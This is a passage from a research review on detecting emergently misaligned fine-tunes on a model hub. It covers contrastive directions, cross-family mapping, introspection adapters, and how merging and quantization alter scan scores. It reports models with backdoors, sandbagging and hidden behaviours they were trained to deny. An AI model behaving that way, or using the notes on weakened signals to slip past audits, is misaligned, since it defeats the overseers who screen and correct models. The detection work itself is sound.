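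Detection was less accurate when the examples came from a new source. A detector trained on adapters from two independent collections of bird photographs recognised bird adapters with an AUC of 0.957. When it was trained on adapters from only one collection and tested on adapters from the other, the AUC dropped to 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection was used for training. Misaligned uploads would be harder still to detect, because their training data may differ from the hub's own examples in subject and format as well as source.

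### A fair test for emergent misalignment

Classifiers can therefore recognise specific backdoors and training subjects from weights, at least when researchers made all the adapters. Emergent misalignment differs from both. Bad and good medical advice have the same subject and format, and neither needs a trigger, so a classifier that learned to recognise medicine would give similar scores to models trained on either.

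Altaf's preference experiment comes closest to isolating this difference, because the real and control models were trained on the same prompts and answers. On unseen questions, the real model chose the better answer 65% of the time and the control 51%. But their updates were almost equally concentrated, at 0.053 and 0.055 on a scale where random noise scores 0.436. Statistics about the shape of an update may therefore carry almost no information about the values a model has learned. The signed cosine did carry some information about them, as it did for contrastive weight vectors, so direction is a better basis for a misalignment scan.

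Most of the models needed for a proper test already exist. Domingues and colleagues paired twelve of their thirteen harmful datasets with harmless versions that keep the same prompts but replace the bad answers with good ones. They trained models on both versions with the same settings and random seed. For each base model, someone could build a contrastive weight vector from eleven pairs, score the two models in the twelfth, and repeat this until every pair had been left out once. Leaving out all the advice datasets, or all the code datasets, would show whether the weights have the same split between advice and code as the activations did.

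Even if the scan made no errors, the false positive rate would remain uncertain. With twelve harmless models per base model, it could be as high as 22%. Pooling all eight base models would lower that limit to about 3%, but even a rate of about 1% would require a hub to retest some 1,500 existing Qwen models. The hub would need to add a few hundred ordinary uploads, covering a wide range of subjects and training recipes, and check their answers to questions to confirm that they were harmless.

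## Experiments on carrying a direction to other model families

The scans described so far need misaligned models made from the same base model as the upload. A hub hosts derivatives of many base models, so finding a direction in one model and carrying it to the others would save a lot of training. Syed tried this with misalignment in four small models. Most of the other evidence concerns simpler concepts, such as refusal or gardening.

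### Why copying a direction fails

A direction is a list of numbers, and the list may have the wrong length for another model. Activations have 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B. Models also have different numbers of layers, such as 16 in Llama-3.2-1B and 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, so it isn't obvious which layers correspond. Families also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so the fifth token of a sentence may cover different letters in each family.

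Even two models of the same shape represent concepts in different coordinates. Suppose someone rotated every activation in a model and adjusted the weights to compensate. The model would give the same answers, but a direction stored before the rotation would no longer correspond to the same concept. Separate training runs have a similar effect, because nothing in training ties a concept to a particular coordinate.

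*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) shows that a signal can be specific to one training run. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a preference for cats generated sequences of numbers, and other models were then trained on those numbers. In copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the share of test answers showing the preference rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. In four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

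### Fitting a map between two models

The usual remedy is to run both models on the same texts and learn to predict one model's activations from the other's. If each row of X_source and X_target holds the two models' activations for one text, the researcher looks for a matrix W such that

X_source · W ≈ X_target

and then carries the direction across:

v_target = v_source · W

Some versions add a constant offset to the prediction. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the offset cancels out.

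Each model must supply one activation per text, even if the two models split the text into different numbers of tokens. Syed used the activation at the last token of the prompt, because both models have read the whole prompt by then. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, instead took each coordinate's largest value across the text. The simplest way to match layers is by relative depth. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, got better results by matching each target layer to a learned mixture of source layers.

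*Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) warns that its maps have up to 4.2 million free parameters (2,048 × 2,048), estimated from only 128 texts. The maps still picked out the matching text from 32 candidates 70% to 97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. But recognising a text is easier than preserving a faint direction along which the texts may hardly vary.

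Allowing only rotations and reflections, a method called orthogonal Procrustes, reduces the problem. Puri and colleagues found that it worked best of five methods but needed a lot of data. It scored 0.36 with 1,000 texts and 0.94 with 50,000 on a test of finding the right feature in the target model, where 1 is perfect. Their reference space had about 16,000 coordinates, so a map between two ordinary residual streams may need fewer texts. Syed used 115 texts and ridge regression, which penalises large entries in W but does not restrict the map to rotations and reflections.

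### Syed's results within each model

Syed took one model of 1 to 3 billion parameters from each of four families (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) and fine-tuned them all on Betley's insecure code with nearly identical settings. In all four, projection onto the model's own v distinguished the fine-tuned model's activations from the base model's with 99.6% accuracy (one error in 230).

That figure is weak evidence of how well v would work for screening. It comes from comparing each fine-tuned model with its own base on the same prompts that produced v, so almost any training that moved the activations consistently would score well, including harmless training.

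Syed's secure-code control addresses this objection, but its result is suspicious. A Qwen model trained on secure code gave an accuracy of 50.0% and an effect size of 0.0. The difference between two averages always gives a direction that separates them, unless the averages are the same, so an effect size of zero means that the secure-code training did not change the average activation. But in the experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, training on safe sports advice moved models about two thirds as far as training on dangerous advice. An adapter that had failed to load would give the same result as Syed's. Even if the result is right, it covers only one harmless model in one family.

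Syed used a pattern-matching program to count answers that contained code or referred to insecure programming, which is also not a measure of broad misalignment. Each base model produced 4 such answers to 115 prompts, and the fine-tuned models produced between 43 and 76. Syed describes the prompts as unrelated to coding, but 15 of them are in a category called "coding". Under Domingues and colleagues' definition, stray code from a model trained on code would not count as emergent misalignment.

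Syed's models may not have been broadly misaligned. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, only two of twelve open-weight models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code. The instruction-tuned models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no consistent effect, and Syed's models are even smaller. The training settings differed from Syed's, but v may still largely represent a tendency to write code.

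Subtracting the direction while the models answered cut the number of answers with stray code by 21 to 51 out of 115. It also worked on 12 new prompts about subjects such as deception and power-seeking.

### Syed's results between models

Syed then mapped each model's direction into the other three and tested whether it still separated the fine-tuned target from its base. The table gives the accuracy for each pair, with the 95% interval in brackets.

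| Source of direction | Qwen target | Gemma target | Llama target | Ministral target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | – | 23% (4–97) | 77% (67–83) | 72% (65–80) |
| Gemma | 77% (64–85) | – | 87% (75–93) | 90% (84–93) |
| Llama | 75% (68–81) | 93% (8–97) | – | 80% (69–84) |
| Ministral | 85% (67–87) | 90% (20–97) | 92% (74–93) | – |

The 23% for Qwen to Gemma is worse than guessing because the mapped direction points the wrong way. Reversing it would give 77%. But a hub could only find out that the direction needs reversing by testing it on a misaligned Gemma model, which the map was supposed to make unnecessary.

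Gemma's wide intervals suggest a further problem. Accuracies of 4% and 97% both mean that the direction separates the two groups almost completely, but with opposite signs. An arbitrary direction could do the same if fine-tuning had moved the activations very far, and by Syed's measure it moved Gemma's much further than the other models' (an effect size of 614, compared with 19 to 96). Syed ran random controls for the steering tests but not for these accuracies, so it is unclear how much the separation depends on the mapped direction being correct.

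In the steering tests, subtracting a mapped direction substantially reduced stray code for six of the twelve pairs. Gemma's direction cut the number of Qwen's answers with stray code from 70 to 27, slightly more than Qwen's own direction did. But for all six pairs, subtracting a random direction of the same length gave at least half the reduction. The smallest of the six reductions, 13 answers, is also close to the variation between runs, since the same Llama model had a count of 72 in one run and 83 in another.

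Random directions worked here even though they had done almost nothing to Qwen in the within-model test, probably because they were longer. Syed subtracted each direction at full length and gave the random ones the same length. If the map produced a much longer vector, the random vectors would also have been longer and would have disrupted the model more.

Syed concludes that screening models across architectures is feasible but correcting them is not. The random controls establish the conclusion about correction, but the accuracies don't show that screening is feasible, because they come from comparing insecure-code models with untouched base models. Screening on a hub requires a mapped direction that gives higher scores to misaligned fine-tunes than to harmless ones, and a direction that mainly tracks stray code could flag ordinary coding assistants.

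### What happens to other concepts

Maps do preserve some simpler concepts. Puri and colleagues took directions for ten concepts, including gardening and video games, from a labelled set of features in Gemma-2-2B and translated them into Llama-3.1-8B. They scored steering by how much it raised the share of texts about the concept, with a maximum of 100. Averaged over five layers, directions computed in Llama scored 37.8, translated ones 32.2 and random ones 2.5. Translation lowered the score by 5.6 points, or about 15%.

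Random directions failed here but not in Syed's experiment, probably because the tests differ. Pushing a model in a random direction is unlikely to make it write about gardening, but many kinds of disturbance could make it stop writing code. When Syed tried the harder test of adding each model's own direction to its base, the number of answers with stray code rose from 4 to 14 in Qwen and didn't rise in the other three models.

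Sudakov and colleagues tested detection, which is closer to a hub's problem. They learned maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, then used a probe trained in one model to predict whether another model's answers to trivia questions were wrong. With their best method, the average AUC was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on the models' relative depth. Maps involving Gemma were the least accurate.

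An AUC of 0.69 would be far too low for a hub to scan uploads with. If the scores of good and bad cases followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about 5% of the bad cases. A scan would average over many prompts, which should help, but averaging can't correct an error that the map makes on every prompt.

A translated direction might change a model's behaviour but still be of little use for scanning. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) studied how Gemma-2-2B handles questions about things that don't exist. A probe on the model's activations separated these questions perfectly from questions about real things (AUC 1.00). The direction that made the model decline to answer had an AUC of only about 0.7 as a detector, and was nearly perpendicular to the directions that detected well.

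Galeone and colleagues also found that the same method can work in several model families, but at different strengths. They built a new direction from each model's own output weights, using words such as "Unfortunately" and "The", so they needed no map between models. Changing behaviour took a strength of 15 in Gemma-2-2B, 5 in Qwen and 1 in Llama. Steering did not work at all in Gemma-2-9B. A hub would likewise have to set a new threshold for each base model, even if it could reuse the direction.

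### Sizes and versions within a family

Mapping should be easier within a family, where models usually share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of text for the versions without chat training. A refusal direction mapped from either model to the other had about the same effect as the receiving model's own refusal direction. On most of the multiple-choice tasks, steering the larger model with a mapped direction gave results close to those from its own direction. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also reports successful transfer between models of different widths, including versions of GPT-2, provided their output layers are similarly oriented.

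These results make it plausible that a misalignment direction could transfer between model sizes, but the experiments didn't test misalignment. Bello and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with maps of this kind. Refusal is also a strong, common behaviour that developers deliberately train into models, unlike emergent misalignment.

A direction can carry over without a map between same-size versions of one model, because they descend from the same training run and share coordinates. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits, including "evil" and sycophancy, from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Without any map, early vectors could still steer the finished model and the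 versions made from it by supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The main findings also held for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved mathematical reasoning usually carried over between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematical versions of a model, though often with only part of the benefit.

However, a vector can pass a steering test without closely matching the final direction. The earliest OLMo vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final ones. If a derivative's shift lay entirely along the final direction, a scan using an early vector would pick up about 30% of it. If the spread among harmless models stayed the same, a standardised score of 8 would fall to about 2.4, below a threshold of 3.

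A hub must also compare each derivative with the version it was fine-tuned from. Galeone and colleagues found that instruction tuning left the angle between their two directions in Gemma-2-2B almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.1197 before and 0.1200 after. But it moved the activations so far along the detection direction that the gap between invented and real things changed sign, from −23.2 to +49.8. If a hub measured a derivative of the instruction-tuned model against the original pretrained one, the score would include the changes from instruction tuning. A single direction might serve several versions, but each version needs its own baseline and harmless comparison set.

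### A fresh direction for each popular base model

A hub can avoid these problems by building a new direction for each base model that people often fine-tune. As an example of the work involved, each of Haseeb and Tahir's three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B took 337 to 397 training steps of 16 examples. They then calculated directions from only 50 pairs of good and bad answers.

The longest run covered at most 13 million tokens, since each example was limited to 2,048 tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 40 minutes for that run. Twelve harmful datasets with matched harmless versions, as in the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, would need 24 runs, or about 16 hours. The same 24 runs on a 32-billion-parameter model would take about a week of processor time.

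A popular base model has so many derivatives that this would take little training per upload. If Qwen's 151,448 derivatives came from 100 base models (an assumed number), each base would average about 1,500, and the hub would do one training run for every 63 uploads it could scan. The directions would also work for later uploads. A popular base model also has enough existing uploads to supply the harmless comparison set. For a base model with only five derivatives, questioning all five would be simpler.

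Advice and insecure code produced nearly unrelated directions in the Olmo model, so the hub should build at least one direction from each for every base model. It may need more examples or longer training to get a clearly misaligned model from code than from advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that changing the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The original insecure code also had weaker effects than advice in earlier work.

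Some base models, such as the Qwen3.8-27B that barely changed in the tests by Domingues and colleagues, may not yield a usable direction. The hub should therefore check its model organisms' answers for misalignment before calculating a direction from them, or the direction may represent medical advice or code instead. If several training methods fail to make a base model misaligned, its derivatives are probably less likely to be misaligned, but the hub would have no misaligned examples to test its scan on.

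Extracting directions from a frozen base model would avoid the training runs, but these directions had weaker effects in the removal experiments. Weight-based detectors would not avoid the per-family work either, since the backdoor classifiers also had to be trained separately for each family. For now, the evidence favours finding a separate direction for each of a few dozen heavily used base models over mapping one direction to all of them.

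## Measurements on fine-tuned models taken from a hub

Researchers made almost all the fine-tuned models described so far, and they chose the training data to produce a fault or to avoid one. A scan of a hub has to handle models that people trained for other purposes. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) measured how each of 213 adapters from Hugging Face changed its base model's answers to harmful requests.

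### The 213 adapters

Of the adapters, 121 modify Qwen3-14B and 92 modify Gemma3-12B-it. Yoshida's team gave every fine-tuned model, and the two base models, 1,523 prompts from four published safety benchmarks. They sorted the prompts into 13 categories, from violence (327 prompts) and cyberattacks (257) down to elections (20). A typical prompt asks for a phishing email that would steal an employee's login details. A judge model scored each answer from 1, a refusal, to 5, full compliance. The shift in a category is

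Δe = mean score of the derivative − mean score of its base model

A positive shift means that the derivative complies with more harmful requests than its base model does, or complies more fully.

The average shift was positive in many categories, even though most of the adapters' makers presumably weren't trying to weaken the model's refusals. Qwen's largest increases included disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. On copyright, however, both families became more cautious on average.

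The shifts varied a lot between models, and in many categories their standard deviation was larger than the average shift. If the shifts followed a bell curve, more than 16% of the models in such a category would have moved in the opposite direction to the average. Many models hardly moved. The team called a shift smaller than 0.08 "largely unchanged", and this was the most common label. A baseline that always guessed it was correct for about 65% of the Qwen results and 54% of the Gemma results across nine categories, measured on the uploads held back for testing.

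Some of the measured shifts are probably noise. In the elections category, a single answer moving from a score of 1 to 3 raises the average by 0.10, which is enough to count as a change, while the violence category would need 14 such answers.

The sample is also not representative of a hub. It contains only adapters, and many look like research artefacts. Two uploaders made 32 of the 121 Qwen adapters, including 17 snapshots from one group's training runs. Some names, such as one containing "direct-refusal", suggest safety training, so part of the spread comes from people who wanted a more cautious model. But the sample also includes pirate impersonators, a tweet generator, a legal assistant and several medical models, which are closer to what a hub receives every day.

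The spread matters more than the average for a scan, because standardising subtracts the average. If ordinary uploads vary as much in their projection scores as they do in compliance, the harmless comparison set will have a large σ. A misaligned model would then need a larger shift to stand out than among a few matched controls in a laboratory.

### Compliance is a different fault

The 1-to-5 score measures compliance with harmful requests, not emergent misalignment. None of these prompts test how a model answers a harmless question.

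When *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5% of the fine-tuned model's answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. Yet the insecure-code model still refused 98.1% of the requests in StrongREJECT, one of the four benchmarks that Yoshida's team used, compared with 99.0% for the secure-code model. The compliance score would therefore have shown almost no change in this clearly misaligned model.

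The gap also appears in Gemma-3-12B, the smaller of Yoshida's two base models. When Domingues and colleagues trained it on their thirteen harmful datasets, deception rose by an average of 0.587 of the maximum possible increase, but dangerous content rose by only 0.083. The base models they tested already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time, so the rise in deception was roughly 18 to 32 percentage points. That is still larger than the rise in dangerous content, which was at most 8 points.

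A high compliance score can also wrongly suggest misalignment, since a model with its refusals removed would score very high without necessarily being broadly misaligned. The 213 measurements therefore show that ordinary fine-tuning often changes safety behaviour, but not how many of the uploads are broadly misaligned, which is what the scan is meant to detect.

### Training a model to describe how it changed

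Yoshida's team collected the adapters to test a different way of screening them. An introspection adapter is an extra LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe, in words, how fine-tuning changed it. To train one, researchers first make many fine-tunes of one base model M, each with a known behaviour. They then write questions such as "How did your behaviour change?" and the correct answer for each model. Finally, they train a single adapter A on all the models at once, keeping everything else frozen, to minimise

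average of −log P(correct answer | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

where Δᵢ is the weight change of the i-th fine-tune. Because A is the same for all of them, it can't store one model's answer. It has to learn to turn whatever Δᵢ does inside the model into a description. Afterwards, anyone can add A to an unfamiliar derivative of M and ask it the same questions.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the method as Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which caused a model to keep mentioning one topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained the introspection adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A judge graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average grade was 4.76, compared with 1.21 when they simply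 asked the model what it had learned. The introspection adapter did not need the code, and it worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead.

The method failed almost completely when an adapter was applied to a different kind of change from the one it was trained on. When the team applied the topic adapter to models trained on news stories, its average grade for naming the story was 1.25. An adapter trained on news stories did no better with hidden topics. The method also could not recover the triggers. A version trained to report the secret code got none of 100 right on any of five models.

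In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader results with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and more varied training. They used hundreds of fine-tunes, including models with odd habits, backdoors and harmful roles. They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a concerning hidden behaviour and were trained to deny it. An investigating agent with the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool. But the agent had ten guesses for each model, so a successful investigation could include nine wrong guesses.

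False alarms are the main problem with using this method on a hub. Shenoy's team report that the adapter tends to invent behaviours seen in training when a model doesn't have them. In a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the adapter reported such behaviour in 33.0% of its answers about two models that sandbagged and in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that did not.

Training the adapter on more harmless models might help, but it can also make its descriptions of misaligned models less accurate. When the team included harmless role-play models in training, the rate of correct descriptions on one group of misaligned test models fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that this training biased the adapter towards describing behaviour as harmless. The trade-off would be extreme on a hub, where nearly every model is harmless.

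### Results on real uploads

In these earlier experiments, the adapter had to report behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into the model. Yoshida's team asked it to report side effects instead. They trained introspection adapters on 99 of the Qwen uploads and 73 of the Gemma uploads, using the measured compliance shifts as the correct answers, and held out some uploads and four categories for testing. No uploader had models in both the training and test sets.

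They also changed the design. In the standard version, each layer outputs

W·x + Δh + B·A·x

where x is the layer's input, W·x is the base model's output, Δh is the upload's contribution, and B·A·x is what the introspection adapter adds. The last term depends only on x, so the introspection adapter never processes Δh separately within the layer. The new version, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), replaces the last two terms:

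W·x + B·[A₁·norm(W·x) ; A₂·norm(Δh)]

The semicolon means one short vector is stacked on the other, and "norm" rescales each input to a standard size. The adapter now receives the base model's output and the upload's change as two separate inputs.

The table shows how well each method predicted whether an upload had become safer, riskier or neither. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and so penalises a method that ignores the rarer ones. The probe is an ordinary classifier trained on the upload's activations.

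| Test | Base model | Most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uploads, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6 / 26.2 | 66.4 / 61.4 | 71.6 / 60.7 | 72.6 / 57.9 |
| | Gemma | 53.7 / 23.3 | 50.9 / 37.9 | 52.7 / 44.8 | 60.6 / 37.1 |
| Familiar uploads, new categories | Qwen | 43.7 / 20.3 | 64.8 / 62.6 | 62.1 / 54.2 | 66.9 / 61.1 |
| | Gemma | 45.0 / 20.7 | 64.7 / 58.0 | 60.9 / 51.8 | 61.2 / 55.1 |
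| New uploads, new categories | Qwen | 48.4 / 21.7 | 45.0 / 39.4 | 47.0 / 33.8 | 56.3 / 43.5 |
| | Gemma | 51.0 / 22.5 | 47.1 / 33.1 | 43.6 / 36.7 | 51.9 / 26.3 |

A hub would mostly test new uploads, where the gains are modest. In familiar categories, DAIA was 7 to 8 points more accurate than a baseline that always gives the most common label. In new categories, it beat the baseline by 8 points on Qwen but only 1 on Gemma. Its macro-F1 on Gemma in new categories was 26.3, close to the baseline's 22.5, so it was probably answering "unchanged" most of the time. There were only 12 new uploads for Qwen and 9 for Gemma, so one unusual model could move these results by several points.

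The probe's results are more relevant to activation scanning. It clearly found some signal, with the highest macro-F1 of any method on new Qwen uploads in familiar categories. But it did much better on uploads it had already seen, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise individual models. The probe read activations on questions about the model's own safety and had to predict compliance, so it did not directly test a misalignment direction. Still, it performed far worse on real uploads than the monitor from Nghiem and colleagues, who reported 2% error rates on models they had trained themselves.

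Accuracy over three labels also doesn't show how often the method calls an unchanged upload riskier, which is what a hub most needs to know. However, introspection adapters can also produce written explanations. When the team asked for a report of 200 to 300 words on each category, both kinds of adapter produced more accurate reports than the uploads alone, and DAIA's were better than the standard adapter's. These reports could guide follow-up tests on a flagged model.

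A shortage of labelled fine-tunes limits all these methods. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that a standard introspection adapter trained on 520 Qwen3-14B fine-tunes began to memorise them within about 300 steps. They made extra training examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes and combining the two descriptions:

θ_new = λ·θ₁ + (1 − λ)·θ₂

with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1. This costs almost nothing, because it needs no further fine-tuning. On AuditBench, the share of self-descriptions that named the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 20%. On the hardest group of models it rose by only 0.36 points. All the AuditBench models have something to hide, so the result gives no information about false alarms. Each introspection adapter also works with only one base model, so it would not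 save a hub from making model organisms for every popular base.

### How often open models become misaligned

A scan is less useful when misaligned models are rare, because a larger share of the models it flags will be false positives. Experiments on many base models measure how easily each becomes misaligned, but not how many uploaded models are already misaligned.

The lowest estimate comes from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (May 2026), which found consistent misalignment in two of twelve open models. The study scored the insecure-code and secure-code versions of each model on 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". It trained the models with two random seeds and counted misalignment as consistent if the insecure-code version scored significantly worse with both. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B met this standard, and three other models scored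 significantly worse with only one seed.

Larger models were more affected (r = 0.67 across thirteen models, including GPT-4o, whose size is estimated). But the correlation depends heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and with so few models it could reflect differences between model families. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill before any misalignment was detectable, so a developer who stopped training early could upload a model that writes insecure code but is otherwise normal.

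Other work also suggests that insecure code is a weak trigger in smaller models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes emergent misalignment only in the versions specialised for programming. That claim is slightly too strong, because Nadaf and, separately, Drake and Eberstadt found emergent misalignment in general-purpose Qwen2.5 models too, though at low rates of about 2% to 5%.

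Bad advice has a much larger effect. Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 39% to 51% of the time after training on bad advice. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, training on reckless medical advice made all twelve models score worse on the unfinished sentences. Some of those sentences concern human safety, so part of the effect may be the models repeating what they had learned. Seven of the twelve also got worse on a separate truthfulness test, which is less similar to the training data.

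Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between the shift and model size. Averaged over their thirteen datasets and eight behaviours, the shift was 0.217 for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, 0.236 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.197 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Harmless versions of the datasets produced almost no shift, so fine-tuning alone did not cause it. Llama-3.3-70B, which appears in both studies, showed no consistent misalignment after training on insecure code, but its average shift across Domingues's datasets was 0.306.

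The 2-in-12 figure mostly reflects the choice of insecure code and a strict standard of proof. Many small open models can become misaligned if the training data is bad enough, though the two newest models in Domingues's group barely changed.

None of this gives the share of misaligned uploads, which also depends on how many people train on such data.

### The missing sample

Nobody appears to have published a sample of ordinary community models with each one tested for broad misalignment. Scans in this field therefore have false positive rates only for harmless models that researchers trained themselves, not for ordinary community models.

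Yoshida's 213 adapters would be a good place to start, because the team published the full list. Asking every model each of the eight standard questions 150 times, as Gupta and colleagues did, would produce about 256,000 answers. A wider test such as EMERGE would better detect models that had mainly become more deceptive. In the same experiment, researchers could extract a misalignment direction from Domingues and colleagues' Gemma-3-12B fine-tunes and calculate a projection score for each of the 92 Gemma uploads.

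The sample would be more useful for measuring false alarms than misses. If 1% of uploads were misaligned, it would contain about two such models, too few to estimate a detection rate. If a scan flagged none of 92 harmless Gemma models, its true false-alarm rate would be at most about 3% (at 95% confidence), provided that the models were independent. The models aren't fully independent, because three uploaders made about 30 of them, and near-copies of one model tend to get the same result. A hub collecting the 300 or so harmless models it needs for each base model would therefore have to limit the number from each uploader.

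## What merging, quantization and stacked adapters do to the signal

Most of the experiments so far tested a single fine-tune at full precision, but many files on a hub have been processed further. Someone may have rounded a misaligned model's weights to 4 bits, averaged them with a harmless model's, or published the model as one of several adapters that users load together. Each of these operations changes both a scan's score and the model's behaviour, often by different amounts.

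### Merging

The simplest merge of two fine-tunes is a weighted average of their weight differences:

ΔW = (1 − λ)·ΔW₁ + λ·ΔW₂

Here λ is the second model's share. The merged ΔW's component along any fixed direction is the same weighted average of the parents' components, so if only the first model has a component along that direction, a half-and-half merge keeps half of it. For small weight changes, the activations average in roughly the same way, so the projection score of a half-and-half merge should be about midway between its parents' scores.

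A cosine falls less, because averaging also shortens ΔW. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are perpendicular and equally long, their average is 71% as long as either. If ΔW₁ also has a cosine of c with a contrastive weight vector and ΔW₂ has a cosine of 0, the merge has a cosine of (c/2)/0.71, or 0.71c. If both have a cosine of c, the merge's cosine rises to 1.41c.

Misbehaviour follows neither pattern. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged published misaligned adapters with harmless adapters and with each other. The table gives the share of broad misalignment that remained after each merge. The baseline is the original model for merges with harmless adapters, and the weighted average of the two parents for merges between misaligned adapters.

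| Base model and partner | Partner's share 10% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |

Merging a misaligned model half-and-half with a harmless one should preserve about half of its extra projection score but almost none of its broad misalignment. A scan could therefore flag a merged model that answers ordinary questions acceptably. The flag may still be useful, because the narrow harm fades more slowly. When the harmless model made up 40% of the merge, the Qwen model trained on bad medical advice kept 37% of its misbehaviour on medical questions, compared with 10% on general ones.

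These figures depend on the harmless adapter and the merging rule. Zhou and Rodolà scaled the harmless adapters to match the misaligned ones. Without scaling, a 10% share of a retrieval adapter removed both kinds of misbehaviour. TIES, a rule that trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts, also weakened the misbehaviour more than plain averaging did. With a 10% harmless share, TIES left 48% of the Qwen model's broad misalignment, while averaging left 85%. The experiments covered only LoRA adapters and did not measure projection scores, so the comparison between score and behaviour is an inference.

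### Rounding to fewer bits

A quantized copy of a fine-tuned model has weights W + ΔW + E, where W is the base model's weights, ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, and E is the rounding error. Subtracting the full-precision base model leaves ΔW + E. The size of E depends on the size of the weights, not on how much fine-tuning changed them. *Can a Frontier LLM Repair a Quantized Network by Tool-Free Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) measured a 4-bit error of about 13% of the typical weight in the network it studied. If fine-tuning changed a model's weights by 1% (an assumed figure), an error of that size would be about 13 times as large as ΔW.

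Some singular vectors could survive this. If E behaves like random noise, it is spread over thousands of directions, and in a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix its largest singular value is about 1/36 of its overall size, or 0.36 times the size of ΔW. An update dominated by one direction would still be detectable, but a rank-32 update with 32 equally strong components, each 0.18 times the size of ΔW, would be lost in the noise.

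Rounding errors affect activations less, because they mostly cancel when a matrix adds up thousands of products to compute each output. Suppose that a matrix has 5,120 inputs, all equal to 1, and that fine-tuning changes every weight in a row by the same amount a. The output then changes by 5,120a. Random rounding errors of size 13a would change it by about 13a × √5,120, or 930a, which is 18% as much.

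Measurements also suggest that quantization mostly preserves directions. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) extracted steering vectors separately from full-precision and quantized versions of the same models. The cosine similarity between the corresponding vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in NF4, a common 4-bit format. In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) found that NF4 changed the average push of a steering map by 11 to 13% of its length, and changed a plain difference between averages by about as much.

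Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, measured weights, activations and behaviour in the same models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on number sequences written by a model that had been told to love pandas. The trained models named the panda as their favourite animal about 55% of the time, compared with 17% for controls. They then quantized both the fine-tunes and the base model and subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. The result kept more than 99% of the original ΔW, measured along the direction of ΔW.

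*BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) explains how such small changes can survive. If fine-tuning moves each weight by a tenth of a rounding step, most rounded weights stay the same. But the original weights lie at different points between steps, so about one in ten rounds to the next step and changes by a full step, which keeps the average change at about a tenth of a step.

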